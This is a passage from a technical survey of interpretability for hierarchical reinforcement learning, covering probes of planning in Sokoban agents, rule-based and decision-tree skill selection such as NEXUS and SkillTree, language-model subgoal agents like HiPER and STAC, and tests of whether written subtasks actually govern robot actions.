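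"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent's behavior but can't confirm them. Its tests cover two games and one kind of agent, so they don't rule out that some maps are accurate. But even an accurate map of a selection policy would be limited. If it highlighted a patch next to a door, it would show that the patch affects the choice of a particular option, but not what that option is for. The paper's own method, changing the scene and observing how the agent responds, is better suited to selection policies. An observer who suspects that the policy picks an option because the door is open can close the door and see whether the choice changes.

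There is little evidence about whether any of this helps people supervise an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories* showed people examples of what an agent would do in other circumstances, and they scored better than with earlier methods on one of two tests of judging agents. Neither this study nor the one on Atari tested whether people can understand a policy that chooses among learned skills. Muñoz and colleagues didn't test their explanations on users, and neither did Beyret and colleagues. The closest result is from *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020), which studied hierarchical explanations of a robot's plans. According to Muñoz and colleagues, its treasure hunt experiments found that people prefer explanations with different levels of detail, but this preference doesn't show that the explanations help people predict what the robot will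 do.

### Plans in a network without options

Some agents make long-range decisions without using options, so there is no record of option choices to read. Researchers must instead look for the decisions in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board, and since boxes can't be pulled, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward, and its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its moves. Its network runs the same computation three times before each move and keeps a set of activations for every square of the board.

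Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent represents two things about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". To check, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict these values from a weighted sum of the activations. A probe given only one square's activations did far better than one given the same part of the board directly, so its accuracy was not just due to what a probe could compute from the board.

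The predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes change when a route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

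A plan that a researcher can decode might still have no influence on what the agent does. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size:

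| Layer of the network | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, so disturbing the agent is occasionally enough to divert it, but their success varied enormously. The probe vectors did much better on average in every layer. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it.

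In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a network of the same design by hand, without using probes. Each channel has one activation per square. They found 59 that hold parts of a planned path, such as "a box will move right from here". When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

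Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move by editing the channels. For box movement, this worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using probes. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probes only 20.7%. Success on the agent's own movement was far below the rates for the agent's route in the table, probably because the tests differ. Taufeeque and colleagues included moves in which the agent was pushing a box, when its own movement channels have no effect, whereas in the handmade levels the agent had to walk to the boxes first.

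Sokoban suits this work unusually well because each activation corresponds to a square and the researchers could guess what a plan would look like. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not identify a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

Work on language models gives further reasons for caution about probes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may carry information about a future event because that information helps with the current word, which would not amount to a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence, then swapped in activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The paper requires a planning feature to affect the planned word, and this test apparently did not meet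 that condition. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) warns that probes trained without regularisation, the usual penalty on extreme weights, favour features that don't behave as expected when researchers intervene on them.

### Steering a frozen model

In the Sokoban work, the researchers chose which concepts to look for. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that finds skills inside a network without labels. The system's selection policy acts by changing the network's activations.

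The experiments began with a *base model* that predicts the next action in recordings of expert agents, much as a language model predicts the next word. The agents had to visit coloured cells in a given order. In one version they moved around a grid, and in the other they controlled the eight joints of a four-legged simulated "ant". The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or labels showing which colour the agent was heading for.

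Linear probes could still recover the current subgoal from the base model's activations, and their predictions improved as the agent revealed more of its route. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a separate *controller* for each subgoal, this time using the true labels. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

Switching on the right controllers in the right order made the model complete sequences that were longer than those it had seen and in new orders. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from the middle through the last layer. Being able to read a subgoal at a given layer therefore does not reliably indicate how well one can change it there.

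The next step was to remove the labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the base model and added a second network, the *metacontroller*, which has to work out for itself which controllers to use and when. During training, its encoder sees the whole recording, including the future. At each step it proposes a code of eight numbers, drawn from a bell curve whose mean and spread it chooses. A switching gate β, between 0 and 1, then decides how much of the proposal to use:

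$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Here z̃ₜ is the proposal and zₜ₋₁ is the previous code. The previous code stays if β is 0, and the proposal replaces it if β is 1. A decoder turns the code into a matrix U, which steers the base model. In options terms, the code selects a skill and the gate β acts as the termination function.

The metacontroller learns by minimising the following quantity, summed over all steps:

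$$-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{KL}\left(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\right)$$

The first term is small when the steered model gives a high probability to the action aₜ that the expert took, given the observations o and codes z so far. The second measures how far the proposal's normal distribution, with mean μₜ and spread Σₜ, is from a standard normal. This second term penalizes information about the future, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

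The gate learns to stay closed most of the time, even though no term in the loss penalises switching. Suppose the code is a single number. A proposal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3α to the loss, while a standard normal distribution adds nothing. When the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can output the standard normal and avoid the penalty. Holding one informative code for 20 steps therefore adds about 2.3α, whereas proposing it again at every step would add about 46α. The penalty is most worth incurring when the expert changes direction, because the old code then stops predicting the expert's actions.

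In Kobayashi and colleagues' examples, the gate stays near 0 and jumps close to 1 when the expert turns to a new colour. They call the match with the true subgoals "essentially perfect". Freezing the base model was necessary, because when they trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again, much as a single option can take over in option-critic.

### What the codes mean

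Well-timed switches show that the metacontroller divides a run in the right places, but not that a code stands for a goal such as "go to blue". To test this, the researchers let the ant run with randomly drawn codes and collected the codes that were active when it reached a given colour. They then inserted those codes partway through new runs in which the cells were in different places. The ant reached the intended colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. In some runs the ant turned round and walked back, which the expert recordings rarely showed.

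A second test used two colours that never followed each other in training. Inserting the code for the second colour after the ant had reached the first raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

Both results suggest that the codes keep their meaning in new situations. But the code for a colour failed in nearly two-thirds of the runs in the first test and about three-quarters in the second. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from noisy random sampling. An ant may have reached blue by accident while following a code that meant something else, so a better way of choosing codes might improve the results.

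Reinforcement learning with the codes provides more support. In *internal RL*, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder that sees the future with a selection policy that sees only the past, and trained it on reward. The agent received a reward only after visiting a whole sequence of colours correctly, which the base model did about once in a million attempts when choosing ordinary actions. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while every comparison method failed to learn within a million episodes. One of those methods, a version whose gate was always open, also succeeded fairly often at the start but couldn't learn from those successes, so the long-lasting codes evidently help with credit assignment as well as exploration.

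Kobayashi and colleagues see this as a possible tool for interpreting larger models. They compare it with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations at a single moment into separate features. A metacontroller might find interventions that last many steps and have a meaning a person can recognise. They haven't tried this on a language model, and they caution that the advantage of internal RL comes from a controlled setting.

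In that setting, interpreting the codes depended largely on knowing beforehand what they could mean. The ant's world has four colours, so the researchers knew which four meanings to look for and could check each switch against the true subgoal. They would have no such list for a language model solving a mathematics problem. It is also easier to observe a code's effect than to explain how it works. For the ant, each code becomes a 256-by-256 matrix, or 65,536 numbers, and the experiments don't trace how that matrix leads the base model to move the ant towards blue.

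The selection policy in internal RL is harder to inspect than most of the others described so far, because its input is the base model's activations instead of a picture of the board, and its output is eight unlabeled numbers. The experiments with inserted codes give some idea of what those numbers do, but they don't show what in the activations leads the policy to choose one code over another.

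## Selection policies built from symbols and rules

A designer can build the selection policy from parts that a person can read, instead of trying to interpret a neural policy after training. A planner, a list of rules or a decision tree chooses among the skills, and neural networks still carry them out.

### Planning over named subtasks

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) used a symbolic planner in *SDRL*. This program searches for a sequence of steps using explicit rules about what each step requires and changes. For the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers named six locations, including the key, the right-hand door and two lower ladders, and wrote rules for moving between them. A hand-built vision program recognised the locations on the screen.

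Each possible move between two symbolic states defines an option, which can start on any screen that fits the first state and stops on any screen that fits the second. A neural network learns how to get from the first state to the second. The planner keeps an estimate of each subtask's long-term reward and looks for a plan with a higher total than the last one. Untried subtasks start with high estimates, so the planner tries them. A subtask that succeeds in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts incurs a large penalty, and the planner drops it.

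The final plan is easy to follow: the player goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, then to the lower left ladder and the key, and then back the same way and on to the door. The agent earned 400 points with this plan after about 1.5 million samples, whereas h-DQN did not reliably reach 400 after 2.5 million. Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the agent's steadier learning to easier subtasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. They treat interpretability as qualitative and did not test it with users.

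### Symbols that come from the skills

A person had to choose those six locations, but Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) showed in *From Skills to Symbols* that an agent can derive its own symbols from its skills. To determine whether one skill can follow another, the agent needs the set of states where the first may end and the set where the second can start. If the first set lies entirely inside the second, the sequence is certain to work. Each set becomes a symbol, and the planner can then use only the symbols.

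Planning with skills is simplest when each skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. "Walk through the door in front of you" ends in a different place for each door, so the agent has to split it into one skill per door. Sets of start and end states learned from data are also slightly wrong, and a small error can make a workable plan look impossible. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. If the first skill ends where the second can start 90% of the time, and the second ends where the third can start 80% of the time, an agent that has started the first skill has a 72% chance of being able to run all three.

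They tested this on a two-armed robot that moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. Using its learned symbols, the robot found each plan in about 5 milliseconds. It turned off the cupboard light before opening the cupboard, because the open door would block the switch, and it opened both containers before picking up the bottle, because it could not open them while holding the bottle.

The symbols had no descriptive names, however. The rule for opening the cupboard required symbol1, symbol3 and symbol4, which the researchers interpreted as "in front of the cupboard", "arms stowed" and "cupboard closed" by looking at pictures of the corresponding states. Once a person has interpreted the symbols, they can spot mistakes in the rules. One rule gave the robot a 4% chance of flipping the light switch merely by driving to the cupboard, an error caused by compressed image data.

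*SkillWrapper* (2025) addresses the naming problem by using large pretrained models to invent readable *predicates*, which are statements about objects that can be true or false, such as "the cupboard is open". It needs no predefined predicates, and ordinary planners can use its rules directly, in simulation and on real robots.

### How NEXUS chooses a skill

NEXUS, the method that Emunds and colleagues propose, uses a short set of rules to map the current state directly to a skill, without a planner. The state is a list of objects and their properties. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen, so the list includes the oxygen level and the positions of the submarines, sharks and divers.

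Each skill has its own reward function and its own value function, Qₙ. Every skill learns from every step, whichever skill is in control. If µ is the selection policy, the agent acts as follows:

$$n = \mu(s), \qquad a = \arg\max_a Q_n(s,a)$$

The agent applies the rule-based selection policy µ at every step, so a skill stops when the rules pick another one. Stopping this often pushed option-critic's skills towards becoming copies of each other, but it doesn't in NEXUS because each skill has its own reward. NEXUS relies on whoever writes those rewards to keep the skills distinct, whereas DUSDi separates skills with a penalty in its training objective.

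These are the rules for Seaquest, which the agent checks in order:

| Condition | Skill |
|---|---|
| Oxygen is low, or all divers are aboard | Surface |
| An enemy is close | Fight enemies |
| A diver is available | Rescue divers |
| None of the above | Fight enemies |

Suppose the submarine is at position (60, 100) with 40 units of oxygen and two of the six divers aboard. A shark is at (90, 100), and another diver is at (60, 130). Oxygen counts as low below 10, and an enemy counts as close within 40 pixels. The first rule doesn't apply, but the shark is 30 pixels away, so the second rule selects "fight enemies". That skill's network then assigns a value to each action, say 1.8 for firing and 1.1 for moving up, and the agent fires. If the shot destroys the shark, the third rule applies and the agent goes for the diver. With 9 units of oxygen, the agent would have chosen to surface despite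 the shark.

Emunds and colleagues also tested a neural selection policy and a *neuro-symbolic* one, in which the rules only decide which skills are allowed. A learned value function Q_µ then picks among them:

$$n = \arg\max_{n:\,c_n(s)=1} Q_{\mu}(s,n)$$

Here cₙ(s) is 1 if the rules allow skill n in state s. The rules always allow fighting in Seaquest, so in the example above the agent could fight the shark or rescue the diver. In the examples Emunds and colleagues show, the agent fights when an enemy is near the diver and heads for the diver when the diver is easier to reach.

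### What the language model wrote

To reduce the manual work, Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the game's manual and a list of the available variables and asked it for skills, rewards and rules. They treated its answers as a first draft. For Seaquest, they reduced the skills from four to three, changed the thresholds, reordered the rules and rewrote the rewards. They wrote all the rewards for the survival game Crafter themselves and derived the neuro-symbolic rules by hand for every game.

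A mistake in the draft shows why someone has to check the code. The draft calculated the number of divers aboard as six minus the number with valid positions on the screen. With no divers visible, it would have counted six aboard and sent the submarine to the surface as if it were full. A person who knows the game can find this error by reading one line, but it would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

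### Scores with and without rules

The main tests used Seaquest, Crafter and Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs past enemies to reach her child. Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with PPO and with PQN, a fast form of deep Q-learning on which NEXUS is based. They also tested BlendRL, an earlier system that combines logical rules for individual actions with a neural policy. Besides the score, they measured progress towards the goals in the games' manuals, and they tested the trained agents in versions of the Atari games without enemies or other threats:

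| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo score | Level completion | Level completion, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
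| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102% | 118% |

In Seaquest, replacing the neural selection policy with rules did not lower the score. In Kangaroo, the neural policy scored more points but did not get as far through the level. The size of the score difference is uncertain because the neural policy's score had a standard deviation of 1,771. A policy trained on points can score well by repeatedly punching monkeys instead of advancing, whereas the rules encode goals from the game's manual.

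The results without threats are mixed. In Seaquest, the agent with fixed rules collected over three times as many divers without enemies as with them, because its rules selected "fight enemies" less often. The neural agent did worse without enemies. Emunds and colleagues conclude that symbolic selection makes agents more robust, but in Kangaroo the agent with fixed rules dropped from 84% to 52%, below the neural agent.

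BlendRL did better than both rule-based versions of NEXUS on most of these measures. Emunds and colleagues argue that BlendRL depends on much more hand-written logic, including detailed conditions for firing at an enemy, and that its rules don't specify the agent's goals.

Three ordinary PQN agents received the same skill rewards as NEXUS but had to learn everything in one policy. All three fell well short of NEXUS, including one that used the symbolic rules to decide which reward applied at each step, so the extra rewards alone were not enough. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the neuro-symbolic agent's learned choices with random choices among the allowed skills, its performance dropped in both Atari games, especially Seaquest.

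They describe the skills as disentangled because agents with skill rewards learned all of them fairly evenly, whereas agents without those rewards mostly learned to shoot in Seaquest. This is good evidence that the skills have different goals. But they measured how much of its own reward each skill earned, which doesn't rule out overlapping behaviour or entangled effects.

### Measuring readability without readers

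Nobody has yet tested whether people understand NEXUS agents, and Emunds and colleagues leave a user study to future work. They instead counted rules and conditions, along with the average number of conditions the agent checks per decision. They compared the results with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual actions:

| Selection policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions | Average checks |
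|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Much of this reduction comes from moving the details into neural networks, which the counts leave out. NUDGE's rules explain why the submarine turned left, while NEXUS's rules explain only why it was fighting. The neuro-symbolic version has the best counts even though it is harder to explain, because the counts also leave out its value function.

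That omission matters in practice because the neuro-symbolic agent's rules left the final choice to a neural network in at least two-thirds of steps. The agent was rescuing divers in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, so the rules allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of steps. Fighting was always allowed, so the network had at least two options in those steps.

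### A decision tree over numbered skills

NEXUS depends on people or language models to write its rules. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the agent learn them as a decision tree. The method first cuts recordings of a robot arm into short segments and trains a network to represent each segment by one of 8 or 16 numbered skills. The tree is then trained by reinforcement learning to choose which skill to run next. At each branch, it converts a weighted sum of the observations into a probability of going left. This probability changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient methods can train the tree.

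Such a tree is still hard to read, because every branch may depend on all the observations. Wen and colleagues therefore recorded 1,000 runs and trained a simpler tree to imitate the choices, with each branch testing one feature, such as the position of an object. For the best version, they kept only the more successful runs. These are the average numbers of subtasks completed:

| Task | Neural selection, continuous skills | Neural selection, numbered skills | Original tree | Simplified tree, best runs |
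|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first sequence | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.25 |
| Kitchen, second sequence | 2.82 | 2.04 | 2.58 | 2.62 |
| Drawer, slider and lights | 2.77 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The trees did not consistently perform worse than the neural methods. However, the last column gives the simplified tree an advantage unrelated to its form, because the neural methods were not trained on a selection of their best runs. When the simplified tree was trained on all the runs, it completed only 2.42 subtasks on the third task.

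The simplified trees in the table have 64 endpoints, but one with only three levels still completed 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen task. A person can easily follow its three tests, but they lead to a skill identified only by a number. To interpret the numbers, Wen and colleagues ran each skill by itself and recorded which subtasks it completed. Many of the skills could contribute to more than one subtask, which makes them hard to name individually. In NEXUS, by contrast, the skills have names, but the agent can't learn the rules for itself.

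### When a concept is missing

A rule can only mention what the state describes. If the object list left out the oxygen level, nobody could write the rule for surfacing, and a neural selection policy with the same list would also struggle. Other gaps affect only the rules. "A diver is available" doesn't distinguish a diver in open water from one behind a shark, but a neural network that receives the positions of the diver and the shark can learn the difference.

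In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the agent never learned to go directly from the key to the lower right ladder, but it could get there by way of the lower left ladder. If the list of locations had lacked that one concept, the lower left ladder, the planner would have had no working way to bring the key back to the door. Lyu and colleagues argue that such knowledge is fairly easy to supply, since many tasks share rules for moving and carrying things, and that a rough model is enough to start with.

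Later planners in this line of work still need some of that knowledge. Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that discovers options by detecting changes in a list of given propositions. In an office task, the list records whether the agent has coffee or mail and whether it has delivered them. When the coffee changes from held to delivered, a language model labels the option "act(coffee, office)", which the agent can use to find the skill again in another task. But the prompt allows only a few listed objects and places, so the model can't name anything the designers left out.

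Deriving symbols from skills avoids this list, but the symbols may not match how people think. In the bottle experiment, the robot had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". Its rule for taking the bottle out of the cupboard instead required the cooler to be empty. The two conditions were equivalent because there was only one bottle, which had to be in either the cooler or the cupboard. With a second bottle in the cooler, the rule would be wrong.

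These policies also depend on detecting objects. In their main tests, Emunds and colleagues took the object list directly from the game, but they also simulated an unreliable detector by removing 10% of objects and adding errors of about 3 pixels. When they added this noise only after training, every method did much worse in Seaquest, although the two rule-based versions still rescued a fairly high number of divers. Agents trained with noise lost little performance. In Kangaroo, adding noise after training improved the results, perhaps because it made the agents explore more. Emunds and colleagues suggest that future agents could detect missing skills or outdated rules and ask a language model for an update.

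### What a readable rule leaves out

Suppose a NEXUS agent surfaces with 9 units of oxygen and hits a shark on the way up. The rule fully explains why the agent was surfacing, but it doesn't explain why the agent failed to avoid the shark, because a neural network chose every movement. Emunds and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to explain the choice of skill and what each skill's training rewards. Wen and colleagues likewise list the neural networks that carry out their skills as a limitation.

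Even a readable reward is an imperfect guide to what a skill does. The final reward for "fight enemies" is +1 when the score rises and −1 when the agent loses a life. In Seaquest, delivering a full load of divers also raises the score, so the reward covers more than the name suggests. The trained network may also have learned its task badly, as many option-critic options did. The rule would still select it, because the rule depends on the state of the game and not on whether the skill works. The planner in SDRL, by contrast, stops using subtasks that keep failing.

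## Subgoals written in natural language

If a selection policy writes its choice as a sentence, the reader doesn't have to work out what a numbered option does. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early agent of this kind. Its selection policy picks an instruction about coloured objects on a table, such as moving one to the left of another, and its lower-level policy earns reward for satisfying that instruction. An instruction mentions only the objects that matter to it, so it has less unnecessary detail than a goal that describes the whole state. Newer agents use language models, which can generate subgoals as free-form text.

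### Keep, switch and act

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single language model to write three things at each turn: the word KEEP or SWITCH, a short subgoal, and an action. After KEEP, the model copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. In options terms, the subgoal identifies the option, and the probability of SWITCH is the termination function. There is no fixed list of options, because a subgoal can be any short phrase.

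The two test environments were ALFWorld, a household described in text where the agent might have to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The main reward comes only when the agent completes the task, which may be dozens of turns after the decision that led to success. HiPER therefore assigns credit separately to each kind of decision, using two value estimates. V^high(s) is the agent's expected return if it writes a new subgoal in state s, and V^low(s, o) is its expected return while pursuing subgoal o in that state.

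For a subgoal that lasts k turns, the credit in its simplest form is:

$$A^{\text{subgoal}} = r + \gamma^k V^{\text{high}}(s') - V^{\text{high}}(s)$$

Here r is the discounted reward collected during those turns, and s′ is the state in which the agent next switches subgoals. Actions receive credit in the same way, but one turn at a time and using V^low. For the last action before a switch, the value of the next state comes from V^high, so the action also receives credit for leaving the agent in a good state to pursue its next subgoal.

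The credit for KEEP or SWITCH is:

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta)\left[V^{\text{high}}(s) - V^{\text{low}}(s,o)\right]$$

In this formula, q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, β is the probability of SWITCH, and o is the old subgoal. Suppose β is 0.4, a new subgoal is worth 7 and the old one is worth 6. SWITCH then receives a credit of 0.6 and KEEP receives −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to switch in similar situations. Option-critic makes a similar comparison between the current option and the best one. No option can be worth more than the best one, so this pushed its options towards stopping at every step. HiPER compares the old subgoal with the average new one, so keeping the old one can be worth more than switching.

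With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO, the strongest non-hierarchical method. Some of this advantage comes from HiPER's output format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GiGPO succeeded on 86.7% of tasks, GiGPO with that format on 91.1%, and HiPER on 95.3%, so the format and the credit scheme each account for about half of the gain in this comparison.

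The subgoals are easy to read but can be imprecise. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the agent writes "find and cool a cup" and keeps this subgoal while it searches three countertops. Once it has the cup, it switches to a new subgoal and goes to the fridge, so the cooling happens under a different subgoal from the one that mentioned it. At every turn, the model also receives the full task, its recent history and the permitted actions, so it could choose sensible actions even if the subgoal had little influence on them.

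### Subgoals that last one turn

A subgoal that changes every turn is little more than a comment on the next action. Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that on more than half of all turns, HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. They also counted the opposite fault, keeping a subgoal that had already lasted eight turns or more.

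Their method, STAC, adds a cost for each fault to HiPER's credit for switching:

$$A' = \bar A - 0.1\,c_{\text{short}} - 0.1\,c_{\text{stale}}$$

Ā is the switching credit, rescaled within each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. c_short is 1 when the agent replaces a one-turn subgoal, and c_stale is 1 when it keeps a subgoal that has lasted at least eight turns. Each is otherwise 0. If replacing a one-turn subgoal has a credit of 0.05, the penalty lowers it to −0.05 and discourages the switch. A credit of 0.5 falls only to 0.4, so the agent can still switch quickly when there is a clear benefit. STAC does not change the task reward or the credit for subgoals and actions.

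The limit of eight turns is a rule of thumb. Solved ALFWorld tasks had an average of 5.6 subgoals, and an episode can last 50 turns, or about nine turns per subgoal. Unlike this limit, a deliberation cost only discourages switching, so it can encourage an agent to keep one option indefinitely.

These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Measure | ALFWorld, HiPER | ALFWorld, STAC | WebShop, HiPER | WebShop, STAC |
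|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that replace a one-turn subgoal | 0.553 | 0.073 | 0.597 | 0.151 |
| Share of turns that keep a stale subgoal | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| Best success during training | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Success at the end of training | 81.5% | 89.3% | 56.5% | 67.5% |

The other model in the main comparison, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, improved from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty on early replacement. Qwen3-0.6B reached 89.2% on ALFWorld with that penalty alone, and 84.1% with only the penalty on stale subgoals. The models are small, and the figures are averages over only three random seeds. That is too few to be confident about these differences in success, but the changes in how often the agent switched subgoals are much clearer.

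Peng and colleagues reported that their agents learned to keep subgoals for several turns. They used larger models from an older series and penalized the agent slightly for each KEEP. Hamidi and colleagues turned this penalty off. Removing it should make switching rarer, so it doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, but it makes the comparison of success rates less certain. When Peng and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 76.6% without the penalty to 95.3% with the best setting. Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned penalty might have achieved the same gains as STAC.

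One HiPER run ended with only 1.6% of its outputs in a valid format but succeeded on 81.2% of validation tasks. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps a usable record of its subgoals.

### Skills stored as code

In HiPER, a neural network both writes the subgoals and carries them out. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave language models a fixed library of 78 skills for NetHack, each written as a short Python program. The model picks a skill by name, such as "explore" or "open_doors", and the program issues the individual key presses. Every skill can start at any time and returns control when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as the player losing health.

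Here a neural network chooses among readable skills, the reverse of NEXUS, where readable rules choose among neural skills. A person can learn what "open_doors" does by reading its code or running it alone, which is impossible with most of the learned skills described so far. However, the code doesn't show why the model chose to open a door.

The researchers tested 14 language models without any training on the game. Each model played with only primitive actions, with only skills, and with both:

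| Average per game | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost of running the model | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills cut the cost because the model makes fewer decisions. They also helped two smaller models trained with reinforcement learning. With the same number of training updates, the models with skills improved their dungeon depth 7.2 times as much as those with only primitive actions, and the models with both improved 8.6 times as much. When Cupiał and colleagues removed groups of skills from the library, agents that could fall back on primitive actions generally lost less performance than those that could not. These gains all depend on people writing good skills in advance, because the agent neither discovers nor changes them.

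### Words or vectors for robots

*Vision-language-action* models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Some write an intermediate subtask first. The model in *Actions as Language* (2025) writes the next subtask, then a plan for moving the robot's hand, and finally the motor commands, which are also text:

$$p(a,m,l \mid o,L) = p(l \mid o,L)\; p(m \mid l,o)\; p(a \mid m,l,o)$$

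L is the person's instruction, o is what the robot observes, l is the subtask, m is the movement plan and a is the list of commands. The instruction appears only in the first factor on the right-hand side, so it can influence the movements only through the subtask. If the model writes the wrong subtask, the later stages cannot check it against the instruction. HiPER's model, by contrast, has access to the original task whenever it acts.

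*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues that words are too coarse to guide a robot's movements. A robot may carry out many short bursts of movement during one written step, and the words may say little about the movement it needs now. The system therefore uses a learned continuous representation instead of text. On two real robots, it raised average subtask success by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5, an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence. Because π0.5 is a different model, the gains may not come entirely from replacing text with a continuous representation.

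The report also calls its representation verifiable, meaning that one can check whether it improves the robot's actions. This check doesn't show what any of the vectors stands for, so interpreting them presents the same difficulty as interpreting any other unlabelled skill variable.

Another disadvantage of writing subgoals in words is delay, since a robot that writes before acting has to wait for the text (*TacitVLA*, 2026). Some systems reduce this delay by running the language model less often than the controller. The controller may then act on text that the model wrote for an earlier observation, so a log could show a clear subtask that no longer fits the scene.

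### Changing the words to see what happens

Researchers can test whether a stated subgoal governs an agent's actions by changing the subgoal and observing what the agent does. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) sets out two conditions for such tests. The action should change as expected when the decisive information changes, and it should stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

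Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran a test of this kind on DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes a few sentences before every ten movements. The text describes the scene and ends with the next step, such as grasping a pot. They replaced this text in 100 simulated episodes:

| Text given to the model | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own text | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
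| Its own text with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

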